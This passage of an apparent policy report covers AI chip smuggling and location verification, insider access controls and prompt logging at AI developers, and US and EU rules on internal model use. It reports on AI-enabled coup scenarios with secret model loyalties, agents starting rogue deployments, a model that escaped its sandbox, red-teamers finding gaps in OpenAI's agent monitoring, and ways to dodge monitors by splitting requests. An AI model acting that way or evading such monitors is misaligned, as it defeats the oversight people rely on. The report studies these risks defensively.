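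The alleged scheme defeated inspections by both the seller and the government. Fortune (2026) describes thousands of dummy servers in the warehouse where the customer was supposed to keep the real ones. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Sun and another person using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels and move them to the dummies. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* adds that the defendants prepared the dummies again when Commerce Department officials planned a visit. Inspectors can't detect this kind of substitution if they only count boxes and read labels.

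Super Micro is not a defendant. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, a contractor. Its independent directors hired a law firm, which brought in forensic accountants, and both report directly to those directors. This matters because Liaw sat on the board, and a compliance team may hesitate to question a deal that a founder supports. One outside commentator told Fortune that the company's compliance team had apparently not detected the scheme.

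Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

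Other smugglers allegedly approached sellers from outside. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company, intending to send them to China through Thailand. The seller's own staff could question that order, whereas in the Super Micro case one of the seller's most senior people was accused of arranging the orders.

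The Stop Stealing our Chips Act could give junior staff a reason to report such deals, because it would reward and protect people who tell BIS about export violations. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

### Checking the chip instead of the label

Four tools could make diversion or misuse harder, and they are at different stages.

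| Tool | What it checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Whether a chip is genuine, and which low-level software it runs | Available on recent data-centre chips |
| Signed code on accelerators | Whether the company has approved a program | Partly available; a version that does not trust the host computer exists in research |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | In use at Nvidia; a legal requirement is before Congress |
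| Customer screening | Who rents the chips, and who owns that company | In use; a US rule has applied to large-scale access since November |

Hardware attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The person checking sends a random number, and the chip returns it with a description of its low-level software, signed with the key. The checker then uses the manufacturer's records to verify the signature. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old answer. If an inspector switched on a dummy server with a real label, it would fail this test.

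Requiring signed code extends the check to the programs that run on an accelerator, or AI chip. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to refuse unapproved programs even if an attacker controls the host, the ordinary server that sends it work. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator could decrypt it. An administrator with full rights over the host could then neither read a model's weights from the chip's memory nor start a private job on it.

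Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Manufacturers' protections are generally not meant to withstand physical attacks, even though data-centre technicians can reach the hardware. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does not require the owner to trust the main processor.

### Finding a chip by the speed of light

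Location verification uses a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

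A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner. A decoy machine near the landmark could answer in time only if it had the chip's secret key. The method can only place a chip within a region, so it would probably catch a move from Malaysia to China but not a move between two warehouses in the same city.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software combines signal delays with operating data from the servers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and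 that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new chief compliance officer will report to both the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board, while the chief security officer will report directly to Huang. The line to the board is important because an officer who reported only to Huang would find it difficult to investigate him. Congress was then examining Huang's relationship with a former technology executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

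### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this kind for exported AI chips. Members of the House introduced it in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. It is not yet law. On 8 December 2026, congressional leaders released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the act, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) on AIAIAI.FYI, a news site relaying Bloomberg. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week.

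The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including regular inspections and location checks by signal, and give it up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the alleged preparations for the Commerce visit in the Super Micro case support the point.

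The Semiconductor Industry Association, a chip makers' group that includes Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia made its own location software compulsory for some customers.

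That largely rebuts the claim that location checks are infeasible, but it leaves open the harder question of whether they work against an owner who wants to defeat them, since a smuggler can disconnect a server. A missing report is still useful evidence if the manufacturer knows which chips should be reporting, though an honest customer may also take a machine offline for repairs.

Nvidia has also argued that backdoors and remote "kill switches" in chips would give hackers a way in. A location check requires neither, because it can report a chip's position without being able to turn the chip off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says signal-based checks protect customers' privacy. It also expects the checks to help sales, since BIS could approve more exports if it could see where chips went.

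Honest customers would still bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements, but he was willing to adopt Nvidia's software if it helped them get approval.

### Who is renting the chips?

A customer whom the chip seller wanted to exclude can still rent time on a chip that never leaves its approved building. Location checks do not detect this, so cloud companies have to screen the people and businesses that rent from them. They can verify a customer's identity, trace its owners and ask what it plans to run. They can also watch for warning signs, such as a small new company that suddenly wants thousands of chips.

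BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access gives overseas data centres a reason to check whether their customers have Chinese parent companies. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest. Only linked sites count together towards the rule's limit of about 758 H100s. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 from each of ten unconnected operators, and all ten would stay below the limit if they had no other such customers. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model on all 7,000 chips, but the company could still run many copies of a finished model.

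*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia also wants foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Revenue is easier to check than each tenant's plans, but a provider could meet the target and still rent almost half its capacity to Chinese companies. Screening also depends on the provider's staff. A sales manager who wants the contract may accept a doubtful ownership record, and an administrator can lend a barred customer someone else's account.

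## How do companies limit and monitor who uses their unreleased models?

An employee can misuse an unreleased model without stealing it, because the company already provides the model, the chips and the login. Defences against copying do little to stop this. For example, capping outgoing data at 1 megabit per second would make copying the weights take months, but a 20-kilobyte plan for a cyberattack would still leave the system in less than a fifth of a second. A company therefore also has to control who may query the model, which requests the model will refuse, and who checks the records afterwards.

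### Risks that begin before release

Developers' early safety policies focused on the public launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, criticises that focus in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. The approach suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer and do little harm before they leave the factory. But a developer's staff may use a new AI model for weeks or months before the public can.

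Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that many of the benefits and dangers of the most advanced models will appear first inside the companies that build them, because the models will be used there first. Apollo found that rules for this internal use were largely missing. It warned that a company might use a misaligned model for AI research, and that a small group might gather power without anyone outside noticing. It proposed written policies on who may use which systems for what, an oversight board, and logs that auditors can check.

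An internal model's lead is arguably usually short, because the company or a rival soon releases something as good. This weakens the case for restricting access to ordinary models, but it matters less for "helpful-only" versions, which companies do not intend to release in that form. The lead could also grow if internal models speed up the research that produces their successors.

### Could a few insiders seize power?

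*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes the most extreme form of misuse. It starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and this limits what any leader can do. If AI systems could do their jobs, a very small group might be able to take over a country, even an established democracy.

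They describe three ways this could happen:

- Political or military leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project builds secret loyalties into systems that others later rely on, such as military robots that pass their security tests and then take part in a coup.
- A few executives or officials get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use them to gain power step by step.

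Controls on unreleased models most directly address exclusive access. They are less effective against secret loyalties, because an insider who has altered a model's training may never need to send it a suspicious request. Davidson and his co-authors therefore also want companies to audit the models themselves.

The argument about exclusive access depends on several assumptions. Models must become much better than people at the relevant tasks, and one group must be far enough ahead that nobody else can use similar models to detect or resist the plan. The models must also obey the insiders. Finally, the insiders must be able to use good advice and hacked computers to gain control over armies, courts and the public.

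This last step is probably the weakest. A model can draft orders for an army, but soldiers may ignore them. The danger would rise sharply if armed forces let AI systems control their weapons, so governments could reduce it by keeping people in charge of those weapons, without changing the developers' internal rules.

Other critics worry more about the AI than about its owner, because a model that could take over a country on request might also do so for its own ends. The two dangers are connected, since people attempting a coup would have to trust the AI with weapons and communications and couldn't easily ask outsiders to check whether it was still obeying them. A failed attempt might therefore leave the AI in control.

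Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing frontier models with several independent groups, so that no one group has an exclusive advantage. This conflicts with the usual security advice to keep the number of users small. Each additional user makes a monopoly less likely but could also leak or misuse the model. A company could compromise by giving supervised access to a few outside institutions, rather than to thousands of people, so that outsiders can still see what the model can do.

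The scenario is a forecast, and there is no public evidence that insiders at an AI company have attempted anything like it. Some of the precautions are still worth taking for more ordinary reasons. A log that executives cannot turn off would help expose an executive who used the model to break into a rival's network, as well as a secret plan against a government.

### Deciding who may use which version

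Few employees need every version of a model. A programmer may want the strongest one for writing code but has no reason to use one without safeguards. A researcher who tests whether a model could help to make a biological weapon may need exactly that version, but only for the test. A company could divide access by task:

| Use of the model | Who might have access | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|
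| Everyday coding and research | Most technical staff | Safeguards stay on, and the system logs requests |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Named testers | An approved project, an expiry date and a review of each session |
| Use without safeguards for other research | A few researchers | Written reasons, and approval from outside the team |
| Changes to safeguards or standing instructions | Very few engineers | A second approver, and a record of the old and new settings |

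The expiry date is simple but useful, because people tend to keep their permissions after they change teams or their projects end. If access ends automatically after 30 days, a forgotten account does not give permanent access to the most dangerous version of the model.

If safeguards stay on for staff, the model can also refuse a harmful request immediately, whereas a reviewer may read the log days later. An employee may still get round the safeguards, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable 5, and may know more than an outsider about how the safeguards work. A company also has to decide who can grant exceptions. If any team leader can switch off the safeguards to save time, staff will soon treat the unrestricted version as the normal one.

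Companies also need someone to approve a model before staff start using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research in sandboxes (isolated test systems) and public release. This stage involves alignment tests and close monitoring. Alignment tests check whether the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They reveal little about whether an employee could do harm with a model that follows instructions, so a company also needs to test the model's dangerous abilities before staff can use it.

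Approval is more useful if the company can withdraw it. In July 2026 OpenAI took an unreleased model out of internal use for further testing after observing problems. The newsletter thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who called the model "well loved" and said that removing it hurt the company's internal work. The newsletter welcomed the decision but warned that patching each new problem as it appears can leave the underlying cause in place.

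### Logging prompts and answers

Just Security expects logs of prompts and answers to deter misuse, help companies find violations and give them the records they need if they decide to report one to the government. The logs should also record which version of the model the employee used and whether its safeguards were on, because a question that is routine in an approved test may be alarming elsewhere.

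People cannot read all of these records. Suppose that 5,000 employees each send 200 prompts a day, a million in total, and that five of these prompts are seriously harmful. An automated filter catches four of the five but also flags one in every thousand harmless prompts:

- The filter raises about 1,004 alerts a day, and only four of them, or 0.4 per cent, are real.
- At ten minutes per alert, reviewers need about 167 hours a day, which is the work of 21 people.
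- If a second AI model reads the alerts and dismisses 95 per cent of the false ones, about 54 alerts remain, which take nine hours to review.

The figures are invented, but whenever misuse is rare, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms, so a company has to check alerts in stages. Each stage can also wrongly dismiss a real case. If the second model in the example dismissed one of the four harmful prompts, the company would catch only three of the original five.

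A careful employee can also split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions. They might ask how a common server handles passwords, then ask for a program that tests many inputs, and neither request would justify an alert on its own. The monitoring software therefore has to analyze each person's requests over days or weeks and link those made through different tools, since the employee can spread the questions between them.

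The person who reviews an alert should not depend on the person who caused it. Reviewers should ask the team leader about a strange prompt, because the leader may know whether it belongs to a real experiment. But the leader may also want to protect a colleague or a deadline, so a separate security team could decide and record its reasons. A second group could recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts to find out whether reviewers are closing cases without reading them.

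The log needs protection because it contains unpublished research and possibly the answers from weapons tests. Anyone who can search it may collect secrets from every team in the company, which would undo the separation between research compartments. Reviewers should see only the material they need to investigate an alert, and the company should log their searches too.

### Rules that also bind executives

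Executives can often override the controls meant to bind them. For example, a written rule might forbid executives from ordering an engineer to create an unlogged account, but it would help only if the engineer could refuse and keep their job.

One remedy is to send a copy of the log to a system that company executives don't control, and to require approval from outside the management team before anyone turns logging off. Apollo's proposed oversight board could fill this role if some of its members did not work for the chief executive. The security team would also need to send alerts about senior staff directly to the board, since an executive could otherwise remove those alerts from the reports.

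Boards have weaknesses too. Directors meet only occasionally, may own shares in the company and usually rely on managers to explain technical matters. They may also hesitate to investigate a founder who appointed them. A company can rely less on its board by giving no one an unlogged or unrestricted account. An executive who wanted one would then need help from several engineers, any of whom might object.

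Engineers can refuse an improper order or report it to the board. This protection could weaken as AI agents take over engineering work, because an obedient agent might carry out the order in seconds. A company could train its models to refuse orders, even from the chief executive, to disable logging or hide an account. It would then also have to stop executives from using a version without that training.

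### What developers say about internal monitoring

Developers have published more about monitoring AI agents than about monitoring the people who use them. An agent can act with an employee's permissions, so the same records may reveal misuse by either. The two problems still differ, because a model that copies a restricted file without instructions has misbehaved, while one that copies it at an employee's request may be doing what its developers trained it to do.

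OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring, followed by a human response. The first layer uses activation probes, small programs that check a model's internal calculations for warning signs. An AI reviewer and AI investigators then examine suspicious cases. This order makes sense because probes take little enough computing power to run on a large amount of traffic, while investigations take too much.

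OpenAI expanded its monitoring after two events in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability on the company's own scale. The company said it was securing its research environments and extending its checks on models' written reasoning.

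In September 2026 OpenAI also introduced a framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers models that behave in unexpected or worrying ways. An employee who used a well-behaved model to plan a crime would not fit that description, so the reports could leave outsiders unaware of such misuse.

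Anthropic describes many of its internal monitoring and security systems in its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6. A METR researcher tested some of these systems for three weeks with Anthropic's help. METR (2026) reports that the researcher found several new vulnerabilities, that Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and that none severely undermined the risk report's main claims.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps as of July. OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated those fixes (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026).

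These tests are stronger evidence than a company's own description because the testers could examine internal systems and interview staff. But they focused on agents, so they do not show whether either company would notice an employee who misused a model slowly and carefully. Agents are also a serious concern. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

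As on a computing cluster, when an agent works under an employee's login, it is unclear which of them gave an instruction, and a dishonest employee could blame the agent. Keeping the original request with every later action would help investigators tell who was responsible.

### Mythos Preview and the contractor's login

Companies also give outside partners access to models that the public cannot use. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted it to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) reports that more than 40 technology companies, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had access and could use the model only to identify and patch critical vulnerabilities. In tests before the announcement,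 the model had escaped from a secured sandbox and reached the internet.

The purpose rule is harder to enforce than the list of companies. A security engineer may need code that exploits a flaw to prove that the flaw is real, and an attacker would ask the model for much the same code. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to know whose software the user was testing and whether its owner had agreed. Anthropic could choose the partner companies, but it would have to rely partly on them to choose and supervise the individual users.

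Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web, the group used the chat service Discord to collect information about unreleased models, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration of Mythos.

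One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and the group apparently combined this insider's access with leaked information. It used details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data for AI, to guess where to find the model. The members reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but they had used it continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

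Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to Euronews (2026), the company had no evidence that the activity had affected its own systems or spread beyond the vendor's environment. The statement did not confirm the access, but the live demonstration is fairly strong evidence that it was real. The group's claim to have done nothing harmful is much harder to verify.

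If the reports are right, neither Anthropic nor its vendor had shut the group out after two weeks of regular use. A company can reduce this risk by approving each contractor for a particular model and checking that approval every time the contractor connects. It should also assume that outsiders will eventually learn the model's address, so a login issued for one vendor task should not also give access to a restricted model.

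Shared accounts cause the same problems at a vendor as on a company's own cluster, and they also hide an outsider who has borrowed the password. A developer can require named accounts in its contracts and cut off a vendor that does not use them. Both are easier with a small supplier than with a partner such as Microsoft or Amazon, whose help the developer may need.

### Privacy and slower research

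A company that logs everything staff type into a model may also collect their questions about an illness, a pay dispute or a complaint against a manager. A manager could use logs meant for catching spies to find out who plans to complain to a regulator. Companies can reduce this risk by telling staff what they record, keeping the logs away from line managers and giving employees a confidential way to report concerns without using the monitored model.

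Employment law may restrict what a company does with an alert. Just Security describes a patchwork of state rules on privacy, automated decisions and other subjects. Suspending people whenever a filter flags them would carry more legal risk than having a trained reviewer hear the employee's explanation first. It would also lead to more mistakes, since most alerts are false.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This protects customers' confidential data, but Google's reliance on old records in the Ding case suggests that it is less suitable for investigating insiders. A company could keep the full text of ordinary prompts for a few months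 and records of sensitive sessions for years. It would then collect less private material without losing the evidence it is most likely to need.

Access restrictions slow some kinds of research more than others. Most programmers would hardly notice if their sessions were logged, and many could work with a model that refuses a few dangerous requests. Restrictions hinder safety researchers more, because they often need to study how a model behaves without its safeguards. A company could approve each of their projects once, with an expiry date and a review of the sessions. This would preserve most of the control without making researchers wait before every experiment.

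## Who outside the company requires or checks internal controls?

No American law sets a minimum standard for how an AI company controls its own staff's access to models. The federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises. California requires large developers to publish their own rules and follow them, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union has a detailed list of security measures, but companies can choose whether to sign up.

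The three main texts are *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final version of the RAISE Act; and the security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where "GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
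|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Any developer of a covered model |
| Protection from insiders | Company describes its own measures | Same | Code lists specific measures |
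| Risks of internal use | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months | Same | Part of a report due when the model goes on the market |
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | 72 hours, on the same condition | Five days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

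### California: publish a plan and follow it

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risks of that use.

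The law does not require any particular safeguard, such as background checks or dual authorisation. A company can comply by describing weak controls and then following them. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, companies have a reason to keep their promises vague.

California officials learn more about internal use than the public does. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this exemption among the late changes to the bill, which had previously required companies to publish the assessments. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information removed, explain why,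 and keep the full version for five years.

Some kinds of insider misuse fall outside the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape human control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". A cyberattack in which an employee directed the model step by step might not meet the last test, because a person was supervising it. An executive's use of a model to manipulate an election probably wouldn't meet any of these tests.

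The rule on reporting incidents has a similar gap. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee copied a frontier model and sold it to a foreign state, the company might not have to report it under this rule until somebody was hurt. According to the same legislative analysis, lawmakers narrowed some types of incident to cases of actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

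### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended act copies California's definitions and its rules on weights and internal use almost word for word, so it has the same gaps. But developers have less time to report an incident than in California. They have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has happened.

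A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it can set any reasonable schedule itself. The New York office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could require more information about insider incidents without a new law.

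The RAISE Act also requires large developers to disclose their owners. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of at least 5 per cent, and a publicly traded company everyone with at least 50 per cent. This could reveal an investor with a conflict of interest, but it would not help the state find an engineer with a secret second job.

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but the final version dropped both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

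### Europe's list of security measures

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet this and other duties, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains. Those that do not sign the code must still comply with the act.

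Signatories to the Code must decide which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The description of outside groups closely follows RAND's third class of attacker, so the Code's minimum is roughly RAND's SL3. The Code's definition of insider threats covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, accidental leaks and AI models that copy themselves.

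The measures for unreleased weights include:

- a register of every device and location that stores them
- background checks on employees and contractors who have access, or could reasonably get it
- a review at least every six months of which people and programs may reach the weights
- limits on how fast data can leave the systems that use them
- checks for tampering with training data
- "periodic personnel integrity testing", which could mean staging an improper request to see whether staff refuse it.

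A signatory can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim. It needs regular security reviews by outsiders only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company itself would normally be the first to judge that. The measures focus on model weights, so they would have done little to protect the chip designs that Linwei Ding copied from Google.

The Code requires developers to show regulators more than the American laws do. By the time a model goes on the market, its developer must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and security measures, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The developer must also report any serious security breach, including the copying of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive details removed.

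The report's timing is a weakness, because the AI Office may not receive it until staff have been using the model for months. The Code applies to development and internal use, so the company should already have its safeguards in place, but the AI Office would find it harder to check them that early.

The AI Act's fines are large enough to matter to a big developer. A fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, while a first violation in California or New York would cost the same company at most $1 million.

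### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The government could examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using its section on the framework to create a compulsory licence.

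The order mentions guarding against insider risk only when the government receives a model. Officials who test the model become additional insiders who could leak or misuse it. The order does not require developers to control their own employees. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order's purpose as protecting federal systems from attacks that use AI and working with companies on security. The national security memorandum that followed the order in the same month offers companies help with vetting but does not require them to accept it.

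Companies may feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had previewed its new model for the government and worked with officials to reduce the risks, yet Commerce imposed export controls on it ten days after the order. The firm also cites reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved organisations.

By mid-October the framework was still secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a company was following it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists some basic points that were still unclear: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

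On 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, name the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord sets out four layers of control, according to 新京报's *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026), a Beijing newspaper's report based on Chinese state television:

1. The company monitors its models and stops them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
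2. An internal team makes sure these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside organisation assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board checks that the company has fixed every problem found.

The third and fourth layers could help guard against insiders, since an outside assessor and an independent committee are harder for an executive to overrule than the company's own security staff. But the accord mainly covers dangerous abilities and misbehaving models, so a company could follow it closely and still fail to notice an employee misusing a model that follows instructions.

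Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

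### Government evaluators inside companies

Members of Congress have made three main proposals for binding rules, none of which is law. The AI policy publication Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

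The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do most to change outside oversight of internal access because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn about an unreleased model while staff were using it and ask engineers whether they followed the written rules, rather than relying on what the company chose to report at release.

To check internal controls, the evaluators would need access logs, lists of exceptions and records of security investigations. If they could see only models and test results, they might miss an executive's unlogged account. Access to these records would make them attractive targets for a foreign intelligence service, so the government would have to vet and monitor them at least as carefully as the company does its own staff. Evaluators who spent years with the same engineers might become reluctant to criticise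 them, though the agency could reduce this risk by moving evaluators between companies.

Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. Of the other two proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That approval would come too late to prevent misuse during internal testing.

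### How could an outsider know that controls work?

Outsiders can learn about a company's controls from four main kinds of evidence, and an insider could escape notice in all of them.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The rules a company says it has | Whether staff follow them, and anything removed before publication |
| Audit | Whether records match the rules | Acts that leave no record, and changes after the audit |
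| Test by an invited evaluator | Whether a particular attack succeeds | Other attacks, and systems the evaluator may not test |
| Incident report | A failure that the company noticed | Unnoticed failures, and those the law does not require it to report |

An auditor would probably have rated Google fairly well while Ding was copying its files. Confirming that the company's controls existed would not have uncovered the theft. Examining a sample of uploads might have, but only if the sample included Ding's.

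Tests give stronger evidence because they show what happens when someone tries to break a rule. METR's testers found ways around OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents that nobody could have found by reading a policy. Similarly, a trusted employee could test insider controls by trying to copy a harmless file marked as secret.

Even a perfect result leaves a lot of uncertainty if the test is small. If an evaluator stages ten thefts, a company that misses a quarter of such thefts would still catch all ten about 6 per cent of the time (0.75^10 = 0.056). To rule out a miss rate as low as 1 per cent with the same confidence, the evaluator would have to stage about 290 thefts and the company would have to catch them all. Real thieves may also be more careful than the testers.

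The evaluator's independence also matters. A company that chooses and pays its auditors can avoid strict ones, and an invited evaluator may worry about losing access. The EU Code tries to address this by requiring independent reviewers to have no financial or managerial dependence on the company and to reach conclusions free from its control.

Incident reports are the least complete record of insider misuse, because they include only misuse that someone has detected. A company with good monitoring may report more incidents than one with poor monitoring, so a regulator that punished every report would encourage companies to look less carefully for misuse. From 2027 California will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but it will generally leave out thefts of model weights that injured nobody.

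### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows that an evaluator can learn a lot from internal data, though little of it may reach the public. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the work.

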